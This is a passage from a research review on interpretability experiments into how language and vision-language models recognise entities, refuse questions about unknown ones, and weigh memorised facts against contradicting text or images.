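The measured effect of steering also depends on how researchers count refusals. Che and Li repeated the steering on 400 questions about unknown entities. When they counted refusals by matching set phrases, as the original study did, the refusal rate with steering was 92%. When they used a language model that they had checked against human labels, the rate was 79%, up from 33% without steering. The effect is still large, but smaller than phrase matching suggests.

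### Attention to the name

These directions could act as a gate in ways other than refusal. Ferrando and colleagues also studied the attention heads that carry attributes from the name to the last position. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one of these heads promotes words such as "Clippers" and "Raptors", and another promotes "NBA". Both heads attend more to the name when the entity is known.

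Steering with the unknown direction reduced this attention even for known entities, and steering with the known direction increased it for unknown ones. The researchers compared each effect with those of ten random latents:

| Random latents that the chosen latent significantly outdid | Known latent, more attention | Unknown latent, less attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
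| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

In Gemma 2 9B, the second-best unknown latent did better, at nine out of ten.

This part of the work is the most relevant to memorised answers about pictures. If a VLM attends more to a logo it recognises, its answer could draw more on what it has stored about the brand. But the experiment measured attention, and didn't show that steering changed how accurately the model recalled facts.

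### A default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe a similar arrangement in a commercial Anthropic model in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. To replace the model's MLP layers, they trained a set of 30 million features, which play much the same role as an SAE's latents. They then traced how the features influenced one another for a given prompt and checked the result by changing features in the original model.

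When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and replied that it could find no record of him. The researchers traced this to a group of "can't answer" features. Features that respond to any exchange between a user and the assistant activate this group, so refusal seems to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names further increase the group's activation. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppressed the group, and the model answered "Basketball".

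Strengthening the known-answer features for Batkin made the model name an apparently random sport, in one case chess. Weakening them for Jordan sometimes led to answers such as "Underspecified". Contrary to expectation, activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. The interventions also had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity, which Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism. They chose their examples from the prompts where the method worked, which they say is about a quarter of those they tried.

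The default probably comes from later training. When the researchers gave the model "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the chat format, it continued with "Pickleball".

### A familiar name without the fact

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who co-wrote the study, it answered that it couldn't name one with confidence.

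Several of the known-entity and known-answer features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. Strongly suppressing them made the model refuse. The model probably recognised the name, which lifted the default refusal, and then guessed a paper that suited his field. It had no mechanism for stopping the answer when the particular fact was missing.

In this case, recognition (r) in the formula r × k × w is high, but recall of the fact (k) is low. An active known-entity signal therefore does not show that the model knows the fact, which needs a separate check.

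### Do models use these directions naturally?

Steering shows that a large edit along a direction can change a model's behaviour. Che and Li argue that this doesn't show the model normally relies on that direction, because a very large edit can affect parts of the model that natural variation never reaches. Editing only at the last token of the name, they set the unknown latent in Gemma 2 2B to a value near the top of its natural range, and then to the far higher value that the published steering produces.

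| Value of the unknown latent | Refusals on 400 unknown-entity questions |
|---|---|
| Unedited (median 4.8, maximum 31.7) | 37.0% |
| About 15.5 | 38.5% |
| About 117 | 49.0% |

The 1.5-point increase at the natural value could be chance. Even the highest value added only 12 points, while repeating the published steering, which also edited the tokens after the name, added 46. Much of the published effect may therefore have come from editing those later tokens.

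All of these questions were about unknown entities, so the first edit only made the latent more active than it usually is for such entities. In a second test, Che and Li paired questions about known and unknown entities and copied the latent's value from one to the other. If the latent fully controlled refusal, giving a known entity the value from an unknown one should raise refusals to the level for unknown entities, and the reverse should lower them to the level for known entities. They also tested directions calculated without an SAE, as the average difference between the model's vectors for known and unknown entities.

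| Share of the natural gap in refusals | Unknown's value copied to known | Known's value copied to unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown latent, Gemma 2 2B | 12% | 7% |
| Known latent, Gemma 2 2B | 5% | 20% |
| Average difference, Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |
| Average difference, Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |

For the unknown latent, 12% is a net change of about five answers out of 148, and none of the four effects for the published latents was clearly different from zero. The average-difference directions had larger effects, but in opposite ways. In Llama, copying the "unknown" value was nearly enough to produce refusals, but removing it from unknown entities barely reduced refusals. Other parts of the model may carry the same information and compensate for the removal.

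Their test of recall is more relevant to memorised answers. It used 500 pairs of questions, one with an entity's common name and the other with a rarer name that models know less well, such as "BFP4F" for the game *Battlefield Play4Free*. Accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name. Copying only the known latent's value from the common name to the rare one lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, while copying the whole vector at that position raised it by 10.6 points.

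So the vector at the name contains what the model needs to answer, but this latent doesn't account for it. The whole vector also contains the attributes the model has already gathered about the entity, so copying it could improve answers by supplying those facts directly, without activating a gate. The result is evidence against this latent being the gate, but a gate could still be spread over several directions.

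### Results in other models

Other studies agree that models carry information about whether an entity is familiar, but disagree about how well this information controls their behaviour. Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, repeated the search in Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model. The best latent had an AUROC of 0.81 and an ordinary probe had 0.89, but the difference could be due to chance. According to Che and Li, steering that latent did not bring the model's confidence closer to its accuracy, and removing several such latents led to more invented answers. Ardoin, Cai and Wunder, in *Where Confabulation Lives*, also found directions linked to invented facts about unknown entities, and changed the model's behaviour by steering with them.

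*Perfect Detection, Failed Control (2026)* examined four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. From the fifth layer on, a probe separated real from fake entities perfectly, but steering the models along the probe's direction barely affected refusals and made invention worse. A different direction controlled refusal but distinguished real from fake entities poorly. The paper attributes the failure to a mechanism that copies the entity's name into the answer and overwhelms the signal that the entity is fake.

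Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, had much more success with Gemma-4-12B. He took the average difference between the model's vectors for well-known athletes and for obscure or invented ones, and added or subtracted it at every position in one layer. Shifting the vectors in one direction raised refusals on well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Shifting them in the other reduced refusals on obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model fluently made up biographies for them. Random vectors of the same size never caused a refusal and often turned the output into nonsense.

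The edits were smaller than those in Gemma 2. By the paper's definition of dose, the edit that ended refusals was about 13% of the length of the model's vector, and the edit that made the model always refuse was about 39%. But the edits applied to every token, including those of the answer, and Brzezinka notes that the results don't show that the model's own familiarity signal controls refusal. Each group also had only 42 athletes, and he calculated the direction from the same athletes he tested it on.

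### Graded or all-or-none

A strict gate is either open or closed. If the gate were graded, better-known entities could influence the answer more even when their facts were stored no more strongly. For example, if attention to a logo rose steadily with familiarity, the memorised answer "three" would influence the output more for Adidas than for a small brand. Bias rates would then match the strength account's predictions, although recognition would be causing the difference.

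Ferrando and colleagues discarded the entities between known and unknown, so their results can't show whether familiarity comes in degrees. The weaker activity for Karpathy than for Jordan suggests that it does, but this is a single comparison.

Brzezinka built a dataset of 1,200 real Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians and 240 invented names. The real entities are spread evenly over ten bands of Wikipedia page views. For each of 12 models, he trained a probe to separate the most popular entities from the invented ones, then used it to score all the real entities. The table shows the rank correlation between these scores and page views.

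| Model family | Training on Polish | Correlation with page views |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik | Specialised in Polish | 0.35 to 0.57 |
| PLLuM | Further training on Polish text | 0.28 to 0.36 |
| Gemma 4 | General multilingual | 0.09 |
| Qwen3 | General multilingual | −0.01 to 0.11 |

In the Polish-trained models, the score rises with popularity, but this does not show that the signal is graded. If the models either recognised each entity or did not, and the recognised share grew from one popularity band to the next, the average score would still rise and correlate with popularity. The smooth response to steering does not show a graded signal either, since a model could switch from answering to refusing at a different steering strength for each athlete. Plotting the scores within one band would help, because an all-or-none signal should produce two separate clusters.

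### Popularity or knowledge

In the same data, the signal follows a model's training more closely than popularity in the world. Page views were identical for all 12 models, yet the correlations differed widely. Further training of Mistral-NeMo-12B on Polish text, which produced PLLuM-12B, raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28. In a similar comparison for the 8-billion-parameter PLLuM model, the correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.36. Model size made much less difference, and the correlation for Qwen3 stayed near zero from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

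It is less clear whether the signal reflects actual knowledge. Bielik-11B answered 6% of questions correctly in the least popular band and 68% in the most popular. Its familiarity score helped predict its errors even after allowing for page views and type of entity, so the score isn't just a stand-in for popularity. But the probe separated real from invented entities far better (AUROC 0.93) than wrong from correct answers about real ones (0.76). The earlier *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know? (2026)* also found that familiarity was a weaker guide to whether an answer would be correct.

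The probes may partly detect how natural a name looks. A classifier given only letter sequences scored 0.79 at telling real names from invented ones, while the probes scored from 0.86 to 0.93 across the four models compared. A probe for images could similarly detect that a logo looks artificial rather than that it is unfamiliar.

### From refusal in text to errors about pictures

A familiarity signal doesn't always lead to refusal. In Brzezinka's tests, the largest Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 models never refused in 1,600 answers each, although their activations separated real from invented entities well. Gemma-4-12B refused 52% to 64% of questions about real people but only 3% of questions about cities, which suggests it had learned to be cautious about biographies in particular.

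Refusal seems to be rare in VLMs too. *Seeing without Looking (2026)* gave five open VLMs multiple-choice questions with "unknown" as an option. On normal images they chose it at most 3% of the time, and none of them chose it when there was no image. But two of the five chose it about 80% of the time when the image was very noisy. *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models (2026)* describes VLMs that give confident wrong answers about rare species and other obscure subjects, and trains models to say "I don't know" instead.

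If a VLM has no default refusal for pictures, recognition can't produce a memorised answer by suppressing that refusal. The model can also count the stripes on a logo whether or not it knows the brand, so it has little reason to refuse a question about how many there are. Recognition's possible effect on attention to the entity matters more here, and researchers could measure it through the bias rate.

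*VLMs Need Words (2026)* provides the closest evidence from images. Models had to match a marked point in one picture to one of four regions in another, and their success depended strongly on whether they knew a name for the pictured entity. When the researchers converted the models' internal vectors into words layer by layer, known entities became steadily easier to identify, while unknown ones did not. Teaching the models made-up names for the unknown entities closed this gap. Recognising a pictured entity therefore changes how a model represents it, but the study didn't look for a general "known entity" direction or test images that contradict a stored fact.

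There appears to be no published test of such a direction on altered pictures. A researcher could build one by sorting logos with the recognition test from *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, although failing that test doesn't prove that a model has no internal trace of the entity. The researcher could then find the direction that separates recognised from unrecognised logos and copy its value from an unrecognised logo into the model's processing of a four-striped Adidas logo. If "three" became less common and "four" more common, recognition would be controlling whether the model uses the stored fact. If the model only made other mistakes, the edit might have damaged its ability to count. Repeating the edit on four plain stripes would help to distinguish these explanations, and using only values that occur naturally would avoid the problem that Che and Li found with steering.

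## Interventions on the recall of facts about pictured entities

When a question shows a pair of Adidas shoes instead of naming the brand, a VLM has to recognise the brand before it can recall how many stripes the logo has. In many VLMs, recognition seems to finish too late for the early layers to supply stored facts, so the models answer fewer questions correctly about pictured entities than about named ones. But when a model does recall a fact about a pictured entity, a sentence that contradicts the fact is often less likely to change its answer than if the entity had been named.

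### Recognition that comes too late for recall

Geva and colleagues found that the early MLPs of a text model add facts to the vector at the last token of a name. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) argue that many VLMs can't use these layers properly for pictures, because the visual tokens have already passed through them by the time the model has identified the entity.

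To measure how much less accurately VLMs recall facts about an entity when it is pictured rather than named, researchers showed 14 VLMs pictures from Wikipedia and asked a factual question about each entity. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions about entities it had named correctly. They then asked the VLM's underlying language model the same questions, with the entity's name in place of the picture. If a VLM had been trained on text and images together, they asked the VLM itself.

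| Correct answers | Entity named | Entity pictured |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41% | 23% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 19% |
| Pixtral-Large (124B) | 68% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% | 28% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49% | 53% |

Eleven of the 14 models did worse with pictures. The LLaVA models, which add vision to a finished language model with relatively little further training, had the largest declines.

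Venhoff and colleagues then estimated how much each layer contributed to correct answers in five of the VLMs. When the entity was named, correct answers depended on the early layers at the name and on the middle and late layers at the last position. When the entity was pictured, the three LLaVA models relied only on the middle and late layers, while Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B also relied on the early layers.

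To test whether the early MLPs were the missing part, the researchers took 100 questions for each LLaVA model that its language model answered correctly but the VLM answered wrongly. They copied the early MLP outputs from the language model's run, which had the entity's name, into the VLM's run. This corrected 35% of the answers on average, compared with 16% when they chose the position at random. The result shows that the VLM lacked what the early MLPs normally supply, but it doesn't show that late recognition was the reason, because the copied outputs may already contain the answer.

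The evidence about timing comes from probes that Venhoff and colleagues trained to identify 50 kinds of object. The probes did poorly until the middle-to-late layers in the LLaVA models, but did well from the start in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, found similarly late recognition by swapping the image vectors of two entities partway through LLaVA-1.5-7B. After swaps at layer 14 or earlier, the model always named the entity that had been swapped in. It mostly named the original entity only when the swap came at about layer 20 or later, so the image positions still determined the identity well past the middle of the model.

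Cohen and colleagues' results also suggest that models recognise familiar entities earlier. In two versions of LLaVA-MORE, they froze the image vectors at an early layer and checked which entities the model could still name. The model answered more questions about those entities than about the rest, whether it was given a name or a picture. They conclude that knowing an entity better leads to earlier recognition, not the reverse. But earlier recognition did not narrow the gap between names and pictures. For one version, the gap was 18 points for the entities recognised early and 15 for the rest. Early recognition may therefore not be enough to close the gap if the identity still reaches the question in a late layer.

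Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, found an even larger gap across seven models, with 85% of answers correct for named entities and 42% for pictured ones. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly when it saw both the name and the picture, which probably favoured the named condition. In the one model they examined internally, the probability of failed answers rose in later layers than that of successful answers, as expected if the model was late to recognise the entity.

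The main problem for the reasoning models in *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* was misidentifying the pictured entity. Adding a telling detail to a model's written reasoning, such as the keys that identify Saint Peter, raised correct identification by 13 points, while adding a general description raised it by two. Once a model has written the correct name, it can use that name to recall facts. This may be why asking for written reasoning raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 28% to 43% in tests by Venhoff and colleagues, though it did not help LLaVA-1.5-7B.

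### Contradicting facts about named and pictured entities

The studies above measure recall without a conflict. Paraselli and colleagues added one by giving the model a short text with a false statement, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo. They then presented the entity by name or in a picture and asked about the same fact. They built 37,970 of these conflicts:

| Subject | Conflicts | Facts |
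|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 2,856 | Occupation, birth year, nationality |
| Buildings | 16,230 | Country, completion year, architect |
| Artworks | 18,884 | Artist, current location |

For each of seven models, the researchers kept a conflict only if the model could name the pictured entity and, without the false statement, answer the question correctly both from the entity's name and from its picture. This left 3% to 7% of the conflicts for each of the six models with published totals. For Gemma-3-12B, 224 of the 5,410 conflicts about which country a building is in remained.

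Of those 224, Gemma-3-12B gave the memorised country five times (2.23%) when the building was named and 186 times (83.04%) when it was pictured. The table shows the three facts that the researchers later studied inside the models. Each cell gives the rate with a name, then the rate with a picture.

| Memorised answers | Building's country | Artist of artwork | Celebrity's occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
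| Gemma-3-12B | 2% → 83% | 6% → 37% | 10% → 25% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 4% → 3% | 13% → 7% | 12% → 13% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 89% → 99% | 26% → 75% | 49% → 77% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 91% → 98% | 37% → 85% | 60% → 75% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 22% → 35% | 4% → 52% | 26% → 61% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 81% → 83% | 24% → 64% | 43% → 60% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 35% → 56% | 15% → 24% | 14% → 22% |

Gemma-3-27B is the clear exception. Its size alone doesn't explain this, because the largest Qwen model still gave more memorised answers for pictures on all three facts.

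The gap also depends on the kind of fact. It was at most about three points in either direction for birth years and below ten points for the current location of an artwork. Some groups are too small to interpret, such as Ministral-3-8B on architects, where the figures come from only ten conflicts.

Paraselli and colleagues note that the gap is largest for the facts that models know best. Another possible explanation is that a picture can suggest these facts. A building's architecture and surroundings offer clues to its country, a painting's style to its artist, and a person's clothes to their occupation. A picture seldom shows an exact birth year or the country where a painting now hangs. A model shown a picture may therefore have visible evidence against the false statement as well as a stored fact.

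The researchers considered whether a model could infer facts about celebrities from visible clues, such as a basketball player's team jersey, without recognising them. They found similar internal patterns for all three kinds of subject, and argue that countries and artists are much harder to infer without recognising the subject. But a model might guess that a pagoda is in Asia without knowing which pagoda it is. Repeating the test with buildings that the model can't name would show how often it rejects a false country from visible clues alone. These clues can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma-3-27B had almost no gap.

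### Removing MLPs and blocking attention

To find the cause of the gap, Paraselli and colleagues intervened on Gemma-3-12B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Ministral-3-8B. They measured the model's preference by the margin

M = log P(memorised answer) − log P(answer in the text),

which is positive when the model prefers the memorised answer. Unlike the share of memorised answers, it can reveal a change in preference that is too small to change the answer.

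The first intervention removed the MLP outputs at the entity's positions, five layers at a time. These positions were the image patches for a pictured entity and the words of the name for a named one. Removing early or middle MLPs moved the margin strongly towards the answer in the text for pictured entities, but had much less effect for named entities. The largest shifts came from the early layers in Gemma and Qwen, and from layers 9 to 14 in Ministral.

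This difference has two possible explanations. MLPs might always contribute less to recall for names than for pictures. Or they might contribute about equally to both until the model processes a contradiction, which suppresses their contribution for names but not for pictures.

To decide between these explanations, the researchers stopped the entity's positions from attending to the false text in every layer up to a chosen one, while still letting the rest of the prompt attend to the false text. They then repeated this while resetting the MLP outputs at the entity's positions to their values from the normal run.

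| Intervention | Effect for named entities | Effect for pictured entities |
|---|---|---|
| Remove early or middle MLP outputs | Small | Large shift towards the text |
| Block attention to the false text | Large shift towards memory | Small shift towards memory |
| Block attention but reset MLP outputs | Most of the shift disappears | Little further change |

This favours suppression as the explanation. Normally, the words "Eiffel Tower" in the question attend to the statement about Tokyo, and the MLPs at those words then contribute less of the stored fact. When that attention is blocked, the MLPs supply "France" again. If the MLPs were simply weak for names, their effect on the answer should not have changed when attention was blocked.

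Gemma-3-27B fits this explanation too. Removing its MLPs had a much smaller effect, and blocking attention moved its answers towards memory for both names and pictures. It therefore seems to suppress the stored fact in both cases, which would account for its small gap.

The MLP result for pictures is less certain. Removing these layers from every image patch may stop the model from recognising the building, in which case it couldn't recall the country and would probably repeat the one in the text. The researchers checked that the models rarely gave answers matching neither source, but this doesn't rule out the problem, because a model that doesn't recognise the building can still copy the answer from the text. Asking the model to name the building after the same intervention would show whether it still recognised it.

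### Giving the model recognised images earlier

If suppression fails because recognition is slow, supplying a recognised entity to the early layers should restore suppression. The researchers tested this with back-patching, a method that *Hopping Too Late* (2024) used on two-step text questions. Back-patching takes vectors from a later layer and puts them into an earlier one, so that they pass through the layers in between again.

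Paraselli and colleagues copied image vectors from the second half of each model in a run without the false statement into the first layer of a run with it. The rate of memorised answers fell in all three models, eventually to near the rate for named entities. Vectors from the middle layers were enough in Gemma, but later ones were necessary in Ministral. The models mostly switched to the answer in the text, although unrelated answers became more common when the vectors came from the last layers.

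This supports the idea that timing matters, but it has the same weakness as removing MLPs. If the moved vectors no longer produce the stored fact, the model may follow the text because it can no longer recall the fact. Other results make this plausible. In the LLaVA models that Venhoff and colleagues tested, back-patching corrected only 13% of failed answers, slightly fewer than copying MLP outputs into random positions did. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) found that back-patching closed 32% of the average gap between text and image versions of several tasks, but had limited benefit for facts about pictured entities. Paraselli and colleagues could test whether the fact survives by asking the same question after back-patching, without the false statement. If the model still answered "France", the vectors would have kept the fact, and suppression would better explain the switch to "Tokyo".

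### Written reasoning and pictures in the text

Written reasoning is another way to get a model to name the pictured entity before it answers. The researchers asked the three models to identify the entity, consider both the text and their own knowledge, and then answer. The prompt included two worked examples, one answered from the text and one from memory.

| Memorised answers | Named: direct → reasoning | Pictured: direct → reasoning |
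|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 11% → 15% | 36% → 43% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4% → 15% | 32% → 31% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 32% → 2.5% | 62% → 33% |

The gap barely changed for Qwen and Ministral. It narrowed for Gemma only because the model gave more memorised answers about named entities.

Slow recognition alone does not easily explain this. Once the model has written "Eiffel Tower", those words could attend to the false statement just as a name in the question would. The image may continue to supply the stored fact because it remains in the prompt. Writing the name would then give the model another way to recall facts, which fits the gains that Venhoff and colleagues found, but would not suppress what the image contributes. Removing the image after the model has written the name would test this.

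In the last experiment, Paraselli and colleagues replaced the name in the false text with a picture. The pictured entities were celebrities and buildings. For example, they gave the model a picture of the Eiffel Tower with the statement that the pictured entity was in Tokyo, then asked about the tower, identifying it by name or with a picture.

When the text showed a picture of the entity and the question named it, all three models now gave more memorised answers than when both used the name. When the question used the same picture as the text, the models gave fewer memorised answers, almost as few as when both used the name. Using a different picture of the same entity in the question reduced memorised answers by less.

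These results suggest that the important step is matching the entity in the question to the one in the text. Two copies of a photograph produce similar vectors in the early layers, so a model can match them before it has identified what they show. Two different photographs of the Eiffel Tower, or a photograph of it and its name, may become similar only after the model has recognised the tower in both. Late recognition can therefore prevent suppression by delaying the match, but a model doesn't always need early recognition to match two inputs.

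### Weaker recall but firmer answers

Late recognition makes a model worse at recalling facts about pictured entities, but when the model does recall a fact, it seems more likely to give the memorised answer even if the text, rather than the picture, contradicts it. These findings are compatible because they concern different terms of the earlier formula r × k × w. Late recognition can lower k, the chance that the model recalls the fact, and can raise w, the chance that a model that has recalled the fact gives the memorised answer despite the conflict.

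Suppose that a model recognises every entity, so r is 1:

| Invented example | k | w | Memorised answers, all entities | Memorised answers, recalled facts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8% | 10% |
| Pictured | 0.50 | 0.60 | 30% | 60% |

The model recalls fewer facts from pictures but gives more memorised answers. Paraselli and colleagues filtered out cases where recall fails, so their results show only the last column. If late recognition lowered k far enough, the model could give fewer memorised answers about pictures overall, even with a high w.

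If the MLPs can supply a fact from the picture, it is still unclear why the model can't match the picture to the name in time to suppress that fact. Recalling the fact and matching the name may require the entity's identity in different forms. MLPs may have learned to respond directly to the visual vectors of the Eiffel Tower, whereas attention may find the matching statement only once those vectors resemble the words "Eiffel Tower".

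That would also reconcile the results for Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Venhoff and colleagues could read an object's identity from the early layers of both models, yet Paraselli and colleagues attribute the models' memorised answers to slow recognition. A probe can learn to read an identity in almost any consistent form, including one that doesn't resemble a name. Venhoff and colleagues also probed for kinds of object, which may be easier to recognise than individual buildings and people. Neither study tests this explanation, but a researcher could measure, layer by layer, how closely each pictured entity's vectors match those of its name, and check whether entities that match earlier produce fewer memorised answers.

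If models recognise familiar entities earlier, as Cohen and colleagues found, fame could affect w in two opposing ways. A more strongly stored fact would raise w, as the strength account predicts, but earlier recognition would give the model more time to suppress the fact, which would lower w. Comparing pictures of famous and obscure buildings might then show little difference in w even if both effects were large. In the experiments on capitals by Yu and colleagues, which used names, the model probably recognises every country quickly, so the strength of the stored fact should matter more.

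### Testing famous and obscure altered subjects

Paraselli and colleagues did not vary popularity. They also favoured famous people when selecting celebrities, and their filter removed most entities that a model knew poorly. A direct comparison would therefore need to start with many more obscure entities. Cohen and colleagues' PopVQA dataset includes page views for 15,395 pictured entities. They too chose popular entities, but the dataset could support a comparison between very famous and moderately famous ones.

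More importantly, unlike in the Adidas example, the pictures were unaltered and the contradiction was in the text. Giving the memorised answer wasn't necessarily an error, since the model was instructed to use both the text and its own knowledge. With a four-striped logo, the model has no name in the text to match. Attention heads that affect whether the model relies on the image or its memory, such as those Ortu and colleagues studied, may matter more there than the suppression found here.

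The same interventions could still be useful for altered pictures. As in the flag comparison suggested for VLMBias, a researcher would pair famous and obscure flags that the model recognises and whose usual star counts it knows, add one star to each, and ask how many are visible. The margin would become

M = log P(usual number) − log P(visible number).

Unlike the bias rate, this margin could show that the model prefers the usual number more strongly for famous flags, even if it gave that number for every flag.

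Removing MLP outputs at the image positions would then test how much stored knowledge contributes to that preference. If M falls about equally for both groups, the result would fit the gate account, provided the model recognises both equally reliably. A larger fall for famous flags would favour the strength account. The edit could also disrupt counting, so the researcher should repeat it on plain stars with no flag around them, subtract any change found there, and check that the model can still name the flags after the edit.

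Blocking attention would be harder to adapt to images. In the text experiment, the false statement and the entity are at separate positions, but the added star is part of the flag. The vision encoder also mixes information between patches before the language model receives them, so blocking attention between the star and the rest of the flag would not fully separate them. Altered animals might work better, because Wang and colleagues could tell many of the tokens that identify an animal from those that show its legs. But leg counts are category facts, so they are less useful for comparing famous and obscure species.

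Back-patching might even have the opposite effect on altered pictures. Earlier recognition seems to help the model find the contradiction in a false sentence and follow it, but when the flag is altered and there is no such sentence, it could give the MLPs more opportunity to supply the usual number, which would increase memorised answers. If back-patching reduced memorised answers instead, the extra processing might have made the added star easier to count. Applying back-patching to plain stars would help test this explanation, since any improvement there could not come from recognising a flag.
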